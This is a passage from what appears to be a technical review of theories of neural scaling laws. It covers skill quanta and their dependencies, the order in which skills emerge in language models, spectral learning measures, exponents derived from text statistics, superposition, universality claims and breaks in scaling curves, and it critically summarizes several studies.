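Minniti and colleagues also turned the candidates into a working model. It agreed with the transformer on 85 per cent of output tokens, but wrote only 46 per cent of complete numbers correctly, against the transformer's 70 per cent. Some candidates had no natural meaning. One, for example, was best summarised as active for words for single digits or when the input had five digits.

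A skill may also have no separate place in the network. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then removed the neurons that mattered least to one family. They removed as many as they could while still being able to restore that family's hardest task with brief retraining. Even then, they could often recover some performance on the second family too. The amount of overlap depended on the random seed, and ordinary training did not discourage it. Extra training with a penalty on the number of neurons in use separated the two families, so the tasks could be solved without overlap.

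A quantum therefore has to be more than a group of similar tokens, though it doesn't have to be a particular set of neurons. The same group should reappear when the sample of tokens, the number of clusters or the random seed changes. The loss on its tokens should fall at the same time in a training run not used to form the group, and near that time each run should have either the whole skill or none of it. Disabling the mechanism should raise the loss on those tokens and few others, and no intervention should remove the skill from half of them while leaving it intact on the rest. The skill's frequency in new text should also help predict when other networks learn it.

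As a control, researchers would also need to run the same tests on a learner without discrete skills, such as linear regression on normally distributed inputs, because spectral clustering always returns the number of groups they ask for. The Pythia clusters come from a single trained model, so they leave most of these questions open. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to check whether their units are stable across runs and reflect mechanisms in the original transformer.

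### When one skill needs another

If some quanta depend on others, their frequency alone doesn't determine the order in which a model learns them. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) formalizes this dependence with the rule that a model acquires a skill only once it has learned all the skill's prerequisites at the level below and at least one concept associated with the skill. The prerequisites form a dependency graph, with an arrow from each skill to those that need it.

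Suppose that α = 0.4 and that the quanta ranked 101 to 150 all depend on the one ranked 1,000. Learning times are proportional to k^1.4, so the quantum ranked 1,000 takes about 25 times as long to learn as the one ranked 100. The 50 common quanta can't be learned until then. If each then takes its usual time, they are all learned by the time training has run another 4 to 7 per cent longer, and together they remove about 27 per cent of the remaining excess loss. The average curve would have an obvious step, caused by a cascade of skills that were frequent enough to learn much earlier.

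The step might disappear if the examples that need the 50 common quanta also help the network learn the prerequisite. Together, these quanta matter for about 2 per cent of tokens. Counting those tokens as uses of the prerequisite would move it from rank 1,000 to about rank 8, so the network would learn it early. If indirect uses count, a prerequisite is always at least as frequent as anything that depends on it, so frequency order and dependency order no longer conflict. But this works only if an example that needs several skills provides a useful gradient for each of them before the network has learned the others.

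Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found a case in which skills are not independent. They trained networks on four simple tasks, each to find the parity of a different set of four bits, and a composite task, to find the parity of all 16. When each of the five tasks made up a fifth of the training data, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task within 2 billion examples. Most of those 27 needed fewer than 200 million examples, and so fewer than about 40 million composite ones. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

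The networks trained only on the composite task got 50 times as many relevant examples and still failed, so frequency can't explain the difference. A network also trained on the simple tasks probably computes the four small parities first and then combines them, without having to learn a 16-bit parity directly. Networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite task less often (19 of 40) and much more slowly. The researchers describe the task as "fairly contrived". A partial solution to a parity task doesn't improve predictions, whereas a language model with half of the relevant information can often predict better.

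Minniti and colleagues studied a milder form of dependence. In their theory, the time to learn a quantum is proportional to its conditional complexity divided by its frequency. Conditional complexity measures how hard the quantum is to learn given what the network has already learned. For example, learning to compute x^8 is easier for a network that can already square a number, because it can square x three times in a row.

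They tested this on parity tasks arranged in a tree, where each "child" task combines the answer of its "parent" with a new parity. When children appeared 1.1 times as often as parents in the training data, the networks learned the child before its parent in none of 96 cases. At twice the frequency they learned the child first in 7 cases, and at five times the frequency in 73. A network can therefore learn the same tasks in a different order when the data changes, and it can learn a composite task directly if it sees enough examples. In a larger tree, learning time was almost inversely proportional to frequency, and each additional level increased learning time by only 14 per cent.

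Dependence also doesn't have to change the scaling exponent. Minniti and colleagues arranged 504 tasks in trees, set their frequencies to give α values of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34, and measured parameter exponents of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32. The data exponents were much less clear. For α = 0.34, the predicted exponent was 0.25, but the first half of the fitted range gave 0.43 and the second half 0.12. These fits came from single runs, and the researchers chose the fitting range after seeing the curves. Still, the parameter results are consistent with the general rule that a power law still holds if delays don't get systematically worse for rarer tasks.

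### Waiting without prerequisites

A network can also start learning one skill only after it has learned another, even when the later skill doesn't depend on the earlier one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "domino effect" in sparse parity tasks, in which a network starts to learn some skills right after it finishes others. This may be because skills compete for limited resources, such as neurons or influence over each update, and the paper develops a "Resource model" of learning.

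Nam and colleagues suggest instead that parameters useful for common skills change much faster than those useful for rare ones, which would keep the skills effectively independent.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by removing a common skill from the training data while keeping the number of examples of a rarer one in each batch unchanged. If the skills are independent, the network should learn the rarer one at the same time as before. If they compete, it should learn the rarer one earlier. If the common skill is a prerequisite, it should learn the rarer one later or not at all. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark effectively ran this experiment when they removed the four simple tasks, and the result suggested that those tasks were prerequisites. A similar experiment on language would be harder to interpret, because removing every sentence that uses a common skill would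 also change the rest of the text.

### The order of skills in language models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for a common order in which real language models learn skills. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, translating a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks, most of which chain simple operations. For instance, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires a grammatical change and capital letters. They tested training checkpoints of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first reached 80 per cent accuracy on each task.

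The order was similar across models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and was never below 0.64. Copying came early, followed by changes of case and grammar, then translation, and finally harder reasoning and composite tasks. The order was also similar across models trained on different mixtures of text and code.

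This is good evidence that the order isn't random, but it doesn't show that skills depend on one another. Models trained on broadly similar text would learn skills in a similar order even if only frequency mattered. The agreement also depends on the definition of emergence. When Liu and colleagues defined it as the point where a model reached 80 per cent of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50 and the lowest to 0.08. They argue that this measure is misleading for weak models, which can reach most of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but the shared order may then partly reflect difficulty, with the hardest tasks crossing a fixed threshold late or never in every model.

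The composite tasks test dependence more directly. In 54 of 76 cases (71 per cent), the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. If the order of a composite and its two components were random, with no ties, the composite would emerge last in only a third of cases and first in another third.

However, the scoring makes this result more likely. A model that gets each of two steps right 85 per cent of the time, independently, gets both right only 72 per cent of the time, so it would pass the threshold on the components before the composite even if learning one step did nothing to help it learn the other. Liu and colleagues also ranked all tasks a model never learned as tied for last, so a composite that never emerged still counts as coming no earlier than its components. Accuracy on many tasks that involved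 spelling a word backwards stayed near zero throughout.

The exceptions are also ambiguous. All three cases in which models could do the composite task before either component involved finding a first letter. The example of the simple task uses a whole sentence, while the composite examples use single words, so the simple task may have been harder. Tests like these measure when a model can pass a task, which is not necessarily when it acquires a mechanism that other tasks use.

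Liu and colleagues found another sign of structure in the models' internal activity. They represented each task by the average activity when a model answered it correctly, then predicted each composite task's learning curve from those of tasks with similar activity. The predictions explained 68 to 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their components lack, perhaps a general ability to carry out operations in sequence. If so, adding up the frequencies of the component skills would not be enough to predict when a model learns to combine them.

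### Board games

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tested the quantization model outside language. AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself, using a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves. Its playing strength grows as a power of the network's size. Neumann and Gros found that in Connect Four and Pentago, a board position's frequency falls as a power of its frequency rank, with an exponent of about 0.8 to 1.0.

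The Zipf distribution of board positions comes mostly from the branching of the game. If each move has seven options, there are 7 positions after one move and 49 after two, and each of the 49 is a seventh as common as each of the 7. Frequency is then roughly proportional to 1/rank. Random play produces a similar curve, so the power law doesn't depend on strategy. The origin of the Zipf distribution is therefore known for board games, unlike for language. But a Zipf exponent of 1 or less corresponds to an α of zero or below, where the formula of Michaud and colleagues no longer gives a scaling exponent, so positions can't simply replace quanta in their derivation.

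Neumann and Gros therefore changed the distribution by adjusting how often trained agents chose moves other than the best one, and looked for a change in the scaling law. The exponent for playing strength changed along with the exponent for rarer positions, over a range where the agents' judgement of the best moves stayed equally good. The relation was not the straight line the quantization model predicts. At the lowest settings, a few popular games accounted for 75 to 90 per cent of positions visited, so it is unclear which part of the distribution affected playing strength.

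The networks' errors give clearer evidence that frequency matters. In Connect Four, the average error in predicting the winner rose steadily from common positions to rare ones. Frequency outweighed difficulty, because the common positions are much harder to evaluate. They come early in the game, when more continuations are possible, so a conventional solver needs far more time for them. But the error rose gradually with frequency rank, without the sharp boundary between learned and unlearned that the simplest skill account predicts. Neumann and Gros attribute this to positions not being independent quanta, though the spectral account would also explain it.

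In two other games, Oware and Checkers, playing strength improved with network size up to a point and then declined. In both, the pieces gradually leave the board, so many games end in the same few positions, which makes these late positions unusually common. Larger Oware networks predicted late positions better than smaller ones but opening positions worse. During training, the largest network's error on openings first fell and then rose, so it lost some of what it had learned. The quantization model doesn't allow for this, since greater scale should only add quanta to those already learned.

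Neumann and Gros suggest that self-play is responsible. As the agents improve, the likely winner from an opening position changes, so the network has to keep relearning it, while the outcome of a nearly finished game stays the same. A language model's training text doesn't change in this way, so this kind of forgetting may be less common in language models.

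## Do spectra and data statistics explain the exponents of trained networks?

If scaling laws come from a spectrum, a real network should learn strong eigenmodes first and weak ones later, and larger networks should learn weaker modes than smaller ones do. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for this pattern in small transformers trained on stories and images.

### Measuring where a network is learning

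They started from the identity for a small step of gradient descent, in which the loss falls in proportion to Σ λ_k·g_k². Here λ_k is an eigenvalue of the eNTK and g_k is the part of the loss gradient along that mode. They split the sum into three factors:

fall in loss ∝ (Σ g_k²) × (Σ λ_k) × position

The loss scale, Σ g_k², measures how strongly the loss depends on the network's outputs. The network scale, Σ λ_k, measures how strongly the outputs respond to the parameters. The remaining factor is the spectral position:

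position = Σ (g_k²/Σ g_j²)·(λ_k/Σ λ_j)

This is the average eigenvalue as a share of the total, weighted by how much of the loss gradient lies along each mode. For the two neighbouring pixels, with eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, the position is 0.95 if all the remaining error is in their shared brightness and 0.05 if it is all in the difference between them.

Calculating the position directly would require the eigenmodes of a matrix with a row for every output on every token in a batch, which can mean 100 million rows or more for a language model. Nikolaou and colleagues calculated it without finding the eigenmodes or comparing pairs of examples. The sum Σ λ_k·g_k² equals the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the parameters, which training already calculates. The network scale equals the sum of the squared lengths of the output gradients on the separate examples. Dividing the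 first quantity by the two scales gives the position. Because a language model has thousands of outputs per token, they estimated the lengths of the output gradients from ten random combinations of outputs. By their estimate, this added about 27 per cent to the computation in the language runs.

Nikolaou and colleagues trained eight models with the Llama 2 architecture, from 1.2 million to 134 million parameters, on about 1.1 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of short stories with a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens. They also trained seven models with up to 12.5 million parameters to predict the next pixel in greyscale versions of CIFAR-5M, a large set of computer-generated images. On both datasets, the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It reached lower values in larger models, while in smaller ones it stopped falling before training ended. On the images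 it sometimes dropped suddenly, which they interpret as the network reorganising its features.

Larger models might reach lower positions because their features change at a different rate, rather than because of their size. To check, the researchers trained image classifiers with maximal update parameterisation (µP), which sets starting weights and learning rates so that the amount of feature learning stays about the same at every width. Larger classifiers still reached lower positions.

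A low position can mean that the network is learning from weak modes, or only that the spectrum has become more even. If 100 modes have equal eigenvalues, the position is 0.01 wherever the gradient lies. Nikolaou and colleagues calculated the actual eigenmodes for a model with 3.8 million parameters, using one story and only 40 of the possible output tokens. After training, more of the gradient lay along weak modes, but the shift was moderate. They expect a larger shift at full scale, where the calculation is not feasible.

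Unpredictable text could also lower the measured position. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next. A perfect model gives each a probability of one half, so it is off by half every time, and the loss gradient on that token never vanishes. Over many such tokens the errors cancel, so the average gradient approaches zero while the loss scale doesn't. The position then falls in any model close to its best possible loss. Larger models may therefore reach lower values partly because more of their remaining error is noise.

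### Frozen features and separate skills

To study the role of feature learning, Nikolaou and colleagues trained only the last layer of each network and froze the rest. The frozen layers either came from fully trained models or were random. The last layer reached a lower spectral position on trained features than on random ones, for every model size and both datasets.

Freezing the features also keeps the eNTK fixed, so the network scale stays constant. When all layers trained, the network scale grew and offset roughly one order of magnitude of the fall in position. Feature learning therefore seems to let a network keep improving on weak modes that would otherwise produce very small updates. But nobody has yet held the position fixed, or deliberately changed the spectrum, to see whether the loss responds as expected. The researchers say such interventions are needed to establish the mechanism.

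The skill account predicts the same decline in spectral position. Suppose each example needs one skill, and skill frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with α = 0.4. The eigenvalues are then these frequencies, and the position before training is about 0.13. Once the network has learned the 100 most common skills, the remaining gradient comes only from rarer ones, and the position falls to about 0.0001. After 1,000 skills it is about 0.000005. A larger network that learned more skills would reach a lower value, and individual jumps would soon be too small to see in the average.

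The measurement therefore supports a claim both accounts make, that networks learn the strong or common components first. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need to know whether each weak mode affects a few tokens or nearly all of them. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest constructing inputs whose loss gradient lies along a single mode, but they say that doing this without fully calculating the eigenmodes is an open problem.

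### An exponent from the statistics of text

Spectral position shows where learning is happening but doesn't predict a scaling exponent. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Francesco Cagnetta, Allan Raventós and two co-authors, uses two properties of text to predict the exponent for scaling with data.

The first is how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance. For each distance n, the researchers tabulated how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs n positions apart than chance would predict. They measured the strongest correlation at that distance by the table's largest singular value, which falls roughly as n^(−β).

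The second is how much additional context helps predict the next token. The entropy of the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards a limit as n grows. In the theory, the gap to that limit shrinks as n^(−γ).

A training set of D tokens gives only an estimate of the correlations, with random errors of about D^(−1/2). The network can detect a correlation at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than this, so the longest useful distance grows as D^(1/(2β)). Cagnetta and colleagues call this the prediction time horizon. If the network quickly learns to use everything within the horizon, the remaining excess loss comes from the context beyond it. That excess is proportional to the horizon raised to the power −γ, which gives

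excess loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

They measured β and γ on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Dataset | β | γ | Predicted data exponent | Left after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 65% |
| WikiText-103 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 72% |

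On TinyStories, ten times the text extends the horizon by a factor of about 3.7.

To test the predictions, they trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style transformers on increasingly large parts of each dataset. They fitted exponents to the best loss at each amount of data and compared the confidence intervals with the predicted ranges. The intervals overlapped for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories, and to all eight points on WikiText. They did not fit any constant in the predicted exponent to these learning curves. Overlap is a lenient test on WikiText, though, because any exponent between 0.116 and 0.166 agrees with the prediction.

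A stricter test used a separate learning curve for each context length. According to the theory, tokens at distance n start to help once D reaches about n^(2β), and the loss with n tokens of context is proportional to n^(−γ). When the researchers rescaled both axes accordingly, curves that had been far apart nearly coincided. On both datasets, the match became visibly worse with values of β outside the measured range. The exception was the Llama-style models on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. Those values would raise the predicted exponent to about 0.25, but the measured learning curve was still compatible with 0.185. The researchers did not explain the discrepancy.

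The prediction relies partly on a trained model. Counting pairs of tokens is enough to measure β, but there are far too many possible contexts to measure γ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of the model trained on the most text. Several architectures gave nearly the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues also seem to have fitted these losses without a floor, although the derivation concerns entropy above its limit. If so, 0.185 and 0.141 describe how steeply the total loss falls and aren't comparable with exponents from fits that include a floor.

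The theory also requires that networks learn to use nearby context faster than the horizon expands. This was true on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, which need too many examples to use long contexts.

Even with the largest datasets, the horizon was only a few tens of tokens. On WikiText the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent should change once the horizon passes that point. It is therefore unclear how well the measured values would predict the exponent of a model trained on trillions of tokens with much longer contexts.

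The calculation behind this success is the same as for a ranked list of skills, with distance in place of rank. For separate skills, the excess loss after learning k of them falls as k^(−α), and the data needed to reach the k-th grows as k^(1+α), so α determines both exponents. If distances behaved like skills, 2β would equal 1 + γ. On TinyStories, 1 + γ is about 1.33, but 2β is 1.76. Extending the horizon is therefore different from learning separate skills one by one, though discrete skills might still be involved at each distance.

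The singular values and the noise threshold look more like the spectral account, but they are properties of a table of token pairs rather than of the network's kernel, and the theory assumes a network that learns its features. The results support the idea that the statistics of the data determine the exponent, but they provide little evidence about whether learning is discrete.

### Scaling without a power law in the data

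These theories all assume a power law in the data and derive one in the loss. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested whether the power law in the data is necessary for the one in the loss in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They made a random graph of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links and generated sequences by walking from point to point along randomly chosen links. Each point was a token, and they trained small transformers to predict the next one.

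Each point in the graph has 13 neighbours on average, and the walk is equally likely to move to any of them. Over a long walk, each of the roughly 107,000 possible steps occurs equally often, so step frequencies don't follow a power law. The graph's spectrum doesn't follow one either, and correlations along a walk decay exponentially.

The excess loss nevertheless fell approximately as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted exponential curves, which had an average squared error about 7 times larger for parameters and 24 times larger for data. This is a fairly easy test for a power law to pass, because an exponential levels off so quickly. A curve that bends more gradually would be a stricter comparison.

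They then trained similar networks on data increasingly like natural language. One dataset came from a bigram model, in which the next token depends only on the current one. They built this model from pairs of adjacent tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They also used text generated by transformers with one or two layers, and finally the web pages themselves.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
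|---|---|---|
| Random graph, about 1,000 points | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,192 points | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram model of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The data exponents for random graphs challenge the two accounts less than they first appear to. A learner that only counts how often each step occurs has an excess loss proportional to 1/D, the variance-limited scaling of Bahri and colleagues. The graph experiments show that a power law in the loss is not by itself evidence of one in the data, but they don't produce the small data exponents typical of language.

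The parameter exponent is harder to explain because the counting argument doesn't involve the size of the network. If each possible step were a quantum, all would be equally common, and the skill account would predict a steep fall at one scale instead of a power law. A defender could reply that the quantization model was never meant to cover a gradual task like estimating a probability.

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a power law might develop in the network's internal activations even when the inputs have none. A spectral theory based on the network's own kernel could then still work, but the spectrum of the data would no longer be enough to predict the exponent. Measuring the eNTK's eigenvalues while a network learns a random graph would test this.

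The language experiments show that the data affects the exponents. Going from bigrams to web text roughly halved the parameter exponent, even though the bigram frequencies already contained a power law (with a break). The extra structure in real text, where the next token depends on much more than the current one, seems to matter more than whether frequencies follow a power law. Likewise, a graph whose number of links per point followed a power law gave results similar to the ordinary random graph's.

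The exponents also depend on the training method. In another set of runs on web text, Barkeshli and colleagues used a standard parameterisation instead of µP, doubled the context length and increased the batch size. The parameter exponent fell to 0.35 and the data exponent rose to 0.51. They also found that the fitted exponents changed with the range of points included. They point out that small networks are often limited by how well they can be trained, so perfect optimisation at every size might remove the power law in N.

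### When features share directions

A network that has to represent many more features than it has dimensions can give them directions that aren't quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that this can produce a power law in the network's width, m, whether or not feature frequencies follow one.

Their model compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list. In the main experiments there were 10,240 possible features, with one active per example on average. The researchers made the features' frequencies fall with rank as a power law, exponentially or linearly. They controlled the amount of superposition separately, by having training pull the features' weights either towards zero or towards a fixed length.

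With little superposition, the network stored roughly the m most common features, and its loss was proportional to the combined frequency of the rest. For Zipf frequencies, that gives an exponent of α, as in both the skill account and the kernel theories. The other two frequency distributions did not produce a power law.

With strong superposition, the network stored all the features, but they interfered with each other. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, and the trained features' overlaps were similar. At a width of 1,000, a typical overlap is about 0.03. The reconstruction error is proportional to the squared overlap, so it falls as 1/m, and all three frequency distributions gave exponents close to 1.

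Feature frequencies still affect the exponent if they fall steeply enough from common features to rare ones. Only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps this small, and the rarer features beyond that number interfere more. Their combined frequency falls as m^(−2α). In their experiments, Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of approximately the larger of 1 and 2α, so it depended on the frequencies only when α was above one half. They could explain the two extremes of this rule but did not derive it.

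Strong superposition would undermine the quantization model's assumption that each quantum occupies its own share of the network's parameters. A wider network would represent every feature slightly more clearly instead of adding new features. The loss on single tokens could then fall gradually with width even if the features were discrete.

Liu and colleagues tested whether real language models behave this way using the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families. Each model's output matrix has one row of m numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. This is weak evidence, because the overlap would also fall as 1/m if the rows pointed in random directions.

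The losses are more informative. The researchers fitted them against width, with a floor for each model family and test dataset, and got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the models of Hoffmann and colleagues. Both are close to 1, but about two margins of error below it. Wider models also tend to have more layers in all these families, so the fits don't isolate the effect of width. The theory also doesn't predict how loss changes with data or training steps.

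### Are the exponents fixed?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that current language models all have the same exponents. On their view, different data or architectural details change only the coefficients. For a model with width m and ℓ layers, they propose

L = E + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

where τ is training time, measured by adding up the learning rate over all the steps. The exponent of 1/3 comes from the theory of softmax and peaked distributions. The width term comes from superposition. For the depth term, they argue that a transformer's layers make similar small corrections with partly independent errors, which average out as the number of layers grows.

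A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a given N, the sum of the width and depth terms is lowest when both dimensions grow as N^(1/3), so the excess loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). If the model sees each text once and the learning rate and batch size stay constant, τ is proportional to D, and the data exponent is also 1/3. Balancing the size and data terms for a given amount of compute means increasing N and D in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The excess loss then falls as C^(−1/6), so using ten times the compute reduces it to 68 per cent of its previous value.

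The exponents from *Chinchilla Scaling*, 0.35 and 0.37, are both close to 1/3. Liu and Gore also found that their formula fitted losses from Pythia and from Farseer, another family of language models. The fits they show hold the exponents fixed and adjust only the coefficients, though they report that letting the exponents vary also works well. They left out some runs with too little training because, they argue, the formula applies only to large, well-trained models.

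Exponents near 1/3 are consistent with an explanation based on data. With α = 0.4, the skill account and the one-pass spectral theory also predict an exponent of exactly 1/6 for optimally divided compute, and their exponents for parameters and data lie on either side of 1/3. Universality requires the same exponents for every dataset, whereas the data-based theories predict that they vary.

The evidence is mixed on whether spectra and data statistics explain the exponents of trained networks. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the data of Hoffmann and colleagues separately at each model size and found data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, with an average of 0.41 after they removed two outliers. Michaud and colleagues had reported a parameter exponent of 0.083. Adding a floor to the Pythia fit nearly doubled the exponent their method gives, which would put it at perhaps 0.16, only half of 1/3.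 But the Pythia models cover a narrow range of widths and depths, and Liu and Gore accept that they provide weaker evidence for the width and depth terms.

The two-layer models allow a rough check of the width term because their depth is fixed. In the runs with the standard parameterisation, width increased 32-fold, from 64 to 2,048, but the number of parameters grew only about 61-fold because most of them are in the vocabulary table. A loss that falls as 1/m would therefore have an exponent of about 0.84 in N, but the measured average was 0.35. The bigram runs came closer, at 0.98. The smallest of these networks are far smaller than the ones Liu and Gore have in mind, so the mismatch is evidence against a universal exponent at small scale but doesn't refute one for large models.

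### The case for the data

Łukasz Dębowski's *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also starts from word frequencies. A text that states facts about a long list of subjects illustrates how the three laws in the title are connected. If the subjects' frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of different subjects mentioned in n sentences grows as n^(1/(1+α)). This is Heaps' law, which linguists know as a law of vocabulary growth. If every new subject brings the same amount of new information, the text's total entropy has a part proportional to n and a power-law part that grows at this slower rate. Hilberg's hypothesis is that the entropy of natural language has such a power-law part.

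Dividing by n gives an excess entropy per sentence that falls as n^(−α/(1+α)), the same exponent as Hutter's for a learner that memorises. The γ values for TinyStories and WikiText would correspond to α of about 0.48 and 0.36. Single words have an α near zero, so the "subjects" would have to be something other than words. Cagnetta and colleagues call Dębowski's construction highly stylised and doubt whether it captures the long-range dependencies of real text.

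Their own results are a stronger reply to the claim of fixed exponents. The learning curves for different context lengths coincide when rescaled with β and γ, and tokens at a distance of 20 start to help at an amount of data that depends on how fast correlations decay in that particular text. Softmax and overlapping features don't explain either result, though they might well produce a power law on any text.

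Both explanations could be correct in different conditions. Liu and Gore argue that the number of training steps, not the amount of unique text, limits current pretraining, so more passes over the same text could keep lowering the loss. The horizon theory describes a limit that more passes can't remove, because rereading a fixed text can't recover a correlation lost in its noise. Width and depth could also have their own exponents, which the horizon theory doesn't cover.

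A direct comparison would involve training networks on parts of several corpora until the loss stopped improving, then fitting every curve with a floor. The data-based theory predicts a different exponent for each corpus, and researchers could work out the order of these exponents beforehand. The two predictions so far, 0.185 and 0.141, differ by only about 1.6 times their combined margin of error, so corpora with more widely separated values of γ/(2β) would make a much better test.

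## What causes breaks and sudden gains, and can they be forecast?

The exponent of a scaling curve changes at a break. If the exponent comes from a ranked list of skills or modes, either the list or the way a network learns the items on it must change at that point. A sudden gain on a test needs a separate explanation, because a test score can jump while the average loss continues on its previous trend.

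### What would bend a curve

The table lists possible causes. All but the last apply to both accounts. "Deduction" marks effects that follow from the formulas for skills and modes but that no experiment described so far has tested.

| What changes | Excess loss on a log-log plot | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The list of skills or modes ends | Steepens as the end approaches | Simulations and parity experiments |
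| Frequencies or eigenvalues fall faster beyond some rank | Steepens | Deduction |
| Frequencies or eigenvalues fall more slowly beyond some rank | Flattens | Deduction |
| A network learns many skills or modes at once | Drops, then continues | Theory and small experiments |
| Data or parameters run short | Levels off | Experiments, including on language models |
| A different source of error becomes the largest | Flattens | Proofs and simulations for linear regression |

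Suppose there are only K = 1 million skills, with α = 0.4. After a network has learned the first n, its excess loss is proportional to n^−α − K^−α. The local exponent is 0.48 after 10,000 skills, 0.66 after 100,000 and 1.65 after 500,000, so the curve steepens long before the network has learned every skill.

This bend isn't visible in the total loss, which equals E + A·(n^−α − K^−α), or equivalently (E − A·K^−α) + A·n^−α. A researcher who doesn't know the true floor, E, would fit a perfect power law with a floor that is slightly too low, and would see nothing unusual until the network had learned the last skill and the loss stopped falling.

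A change in the Zipf slope is hidden in the same way. Until the network reaches the rank where the slope changes, the skills beyond that rank add only a constant to the loss. If those skills are rarer than the first stretch suggests, the fitted floor is too low and the forecast is too optimistic, even though the excess loss later becomes steeper. If they are more common, the loss eventually falls below the fitted floor. This reasoning also applies to eigenvalues, but it assumes a sharp boundary between what the network has learned and what it hasn't. When the boundary is wide, as in training by gradient descent, early points contain a little information about the tail.

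Maloney and colleagues simulated the end of the list in their spectral model, using 1,000 hidden modes. With noiseless labels and more parameters than modes, the loss fell as a power of the number of examples, then dropped rapidly to zero as that number reached 1,000. While N and D are both smaller than the number of modes, M, their corrected law is

L = L0·[(1/N + 1/D)^α − (1/M)^α]

which contains the same subtraction as the formula for skills. With noisy labels, the loss falls as 1/D once N and D both exceed M. They suggested that a change to an exponent of 1 at an otherwise unexplained scale could be a sign of having reached the end of the list. In 2022 they saw no such effect in language models. The exponent of 1 also requires the noise in different examples to be independent, which may not be true of text.

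The plateaus in their joint law come instead from a shortage of parameters or data, and they appear however many modes remain. Bottlenecks in the skill account also produce plateaus, so we can't use this kind of break to tell the two accounts apart.

A group of skills learned together makes a visible step in the loss only if the group is large. Each new skill after the first n removes about α/n of the excess loss, so with α = 0.4, removing a tenth of it takes about n/4 more skills, which is 250 after the first 1,000 and 250,000 after the first million. That many skills could be learned together if they share a prerequisite or have equal frequencies, and that many modes could be learned together if they have equal eigenvalues. Small irregularities in the ranking could not bring enough skills together to make a visible step.

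### When a different error takes over

Some breaks don't require any irregularity in the data. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies linear regression on N random mixtures of modes, with fresh examples at every training step. It shows that the loss is approximately a sum of four power laws. The largest term can change during training, which can produce a break.

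For example, let the eigenvalues be proportional to k^−2 and the contributions of the modes to the loss be proportional to k^−3.5, so that the strongest modes contain most of the answer. Ignoring constants, the loss after S steps is

S^(−1.25) + N^(−1)·S^(−0.5) + N^(−2) + S^(−1.5)

The first term comes from modes the network has not yet learned. The second arises because random mixing spreads a small part of the strong modes over many weak directions, which are slow to learn. The third is error that remains because the network has too few parameters, and the fourth is noise from training on random examples. With N = 1,000, the loss curve has two breaks even though the spectrum is a perfect power law. The exponent changes from 1.25 to 0.5 at about step 10,000, and the loss levels off at about step 1 million.

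These breaks disappear when each compute budget is used to train the network size that gives the lowest loss. Paquette and colleagues found that training through the slow middle stretch is never the best use of compute, because a larger network would reach a lower loss with the same budget. In the example, the lowest loss for each budget follows a single power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.71. The "phases" in the paper's title are different combinations of spectrum and target, each with its own scaling law, not stages in the training of one network. For an equally weighted target, only the terms for training steps and parameters matter, as in the one-pass theory of Lin and colleagues.

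A fitted exponent can also drift without any break. Paquette and colleagues found that measured exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they could reach in a day on one A100 graphics processor. Near the boundary between two phases, the drift can continue over an extremely long range of scales. If this happens even in a model with only three adjustable properties, a slight bend in a language model's curve is weak evidence of a change in its data.

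### Thresholds and test scores

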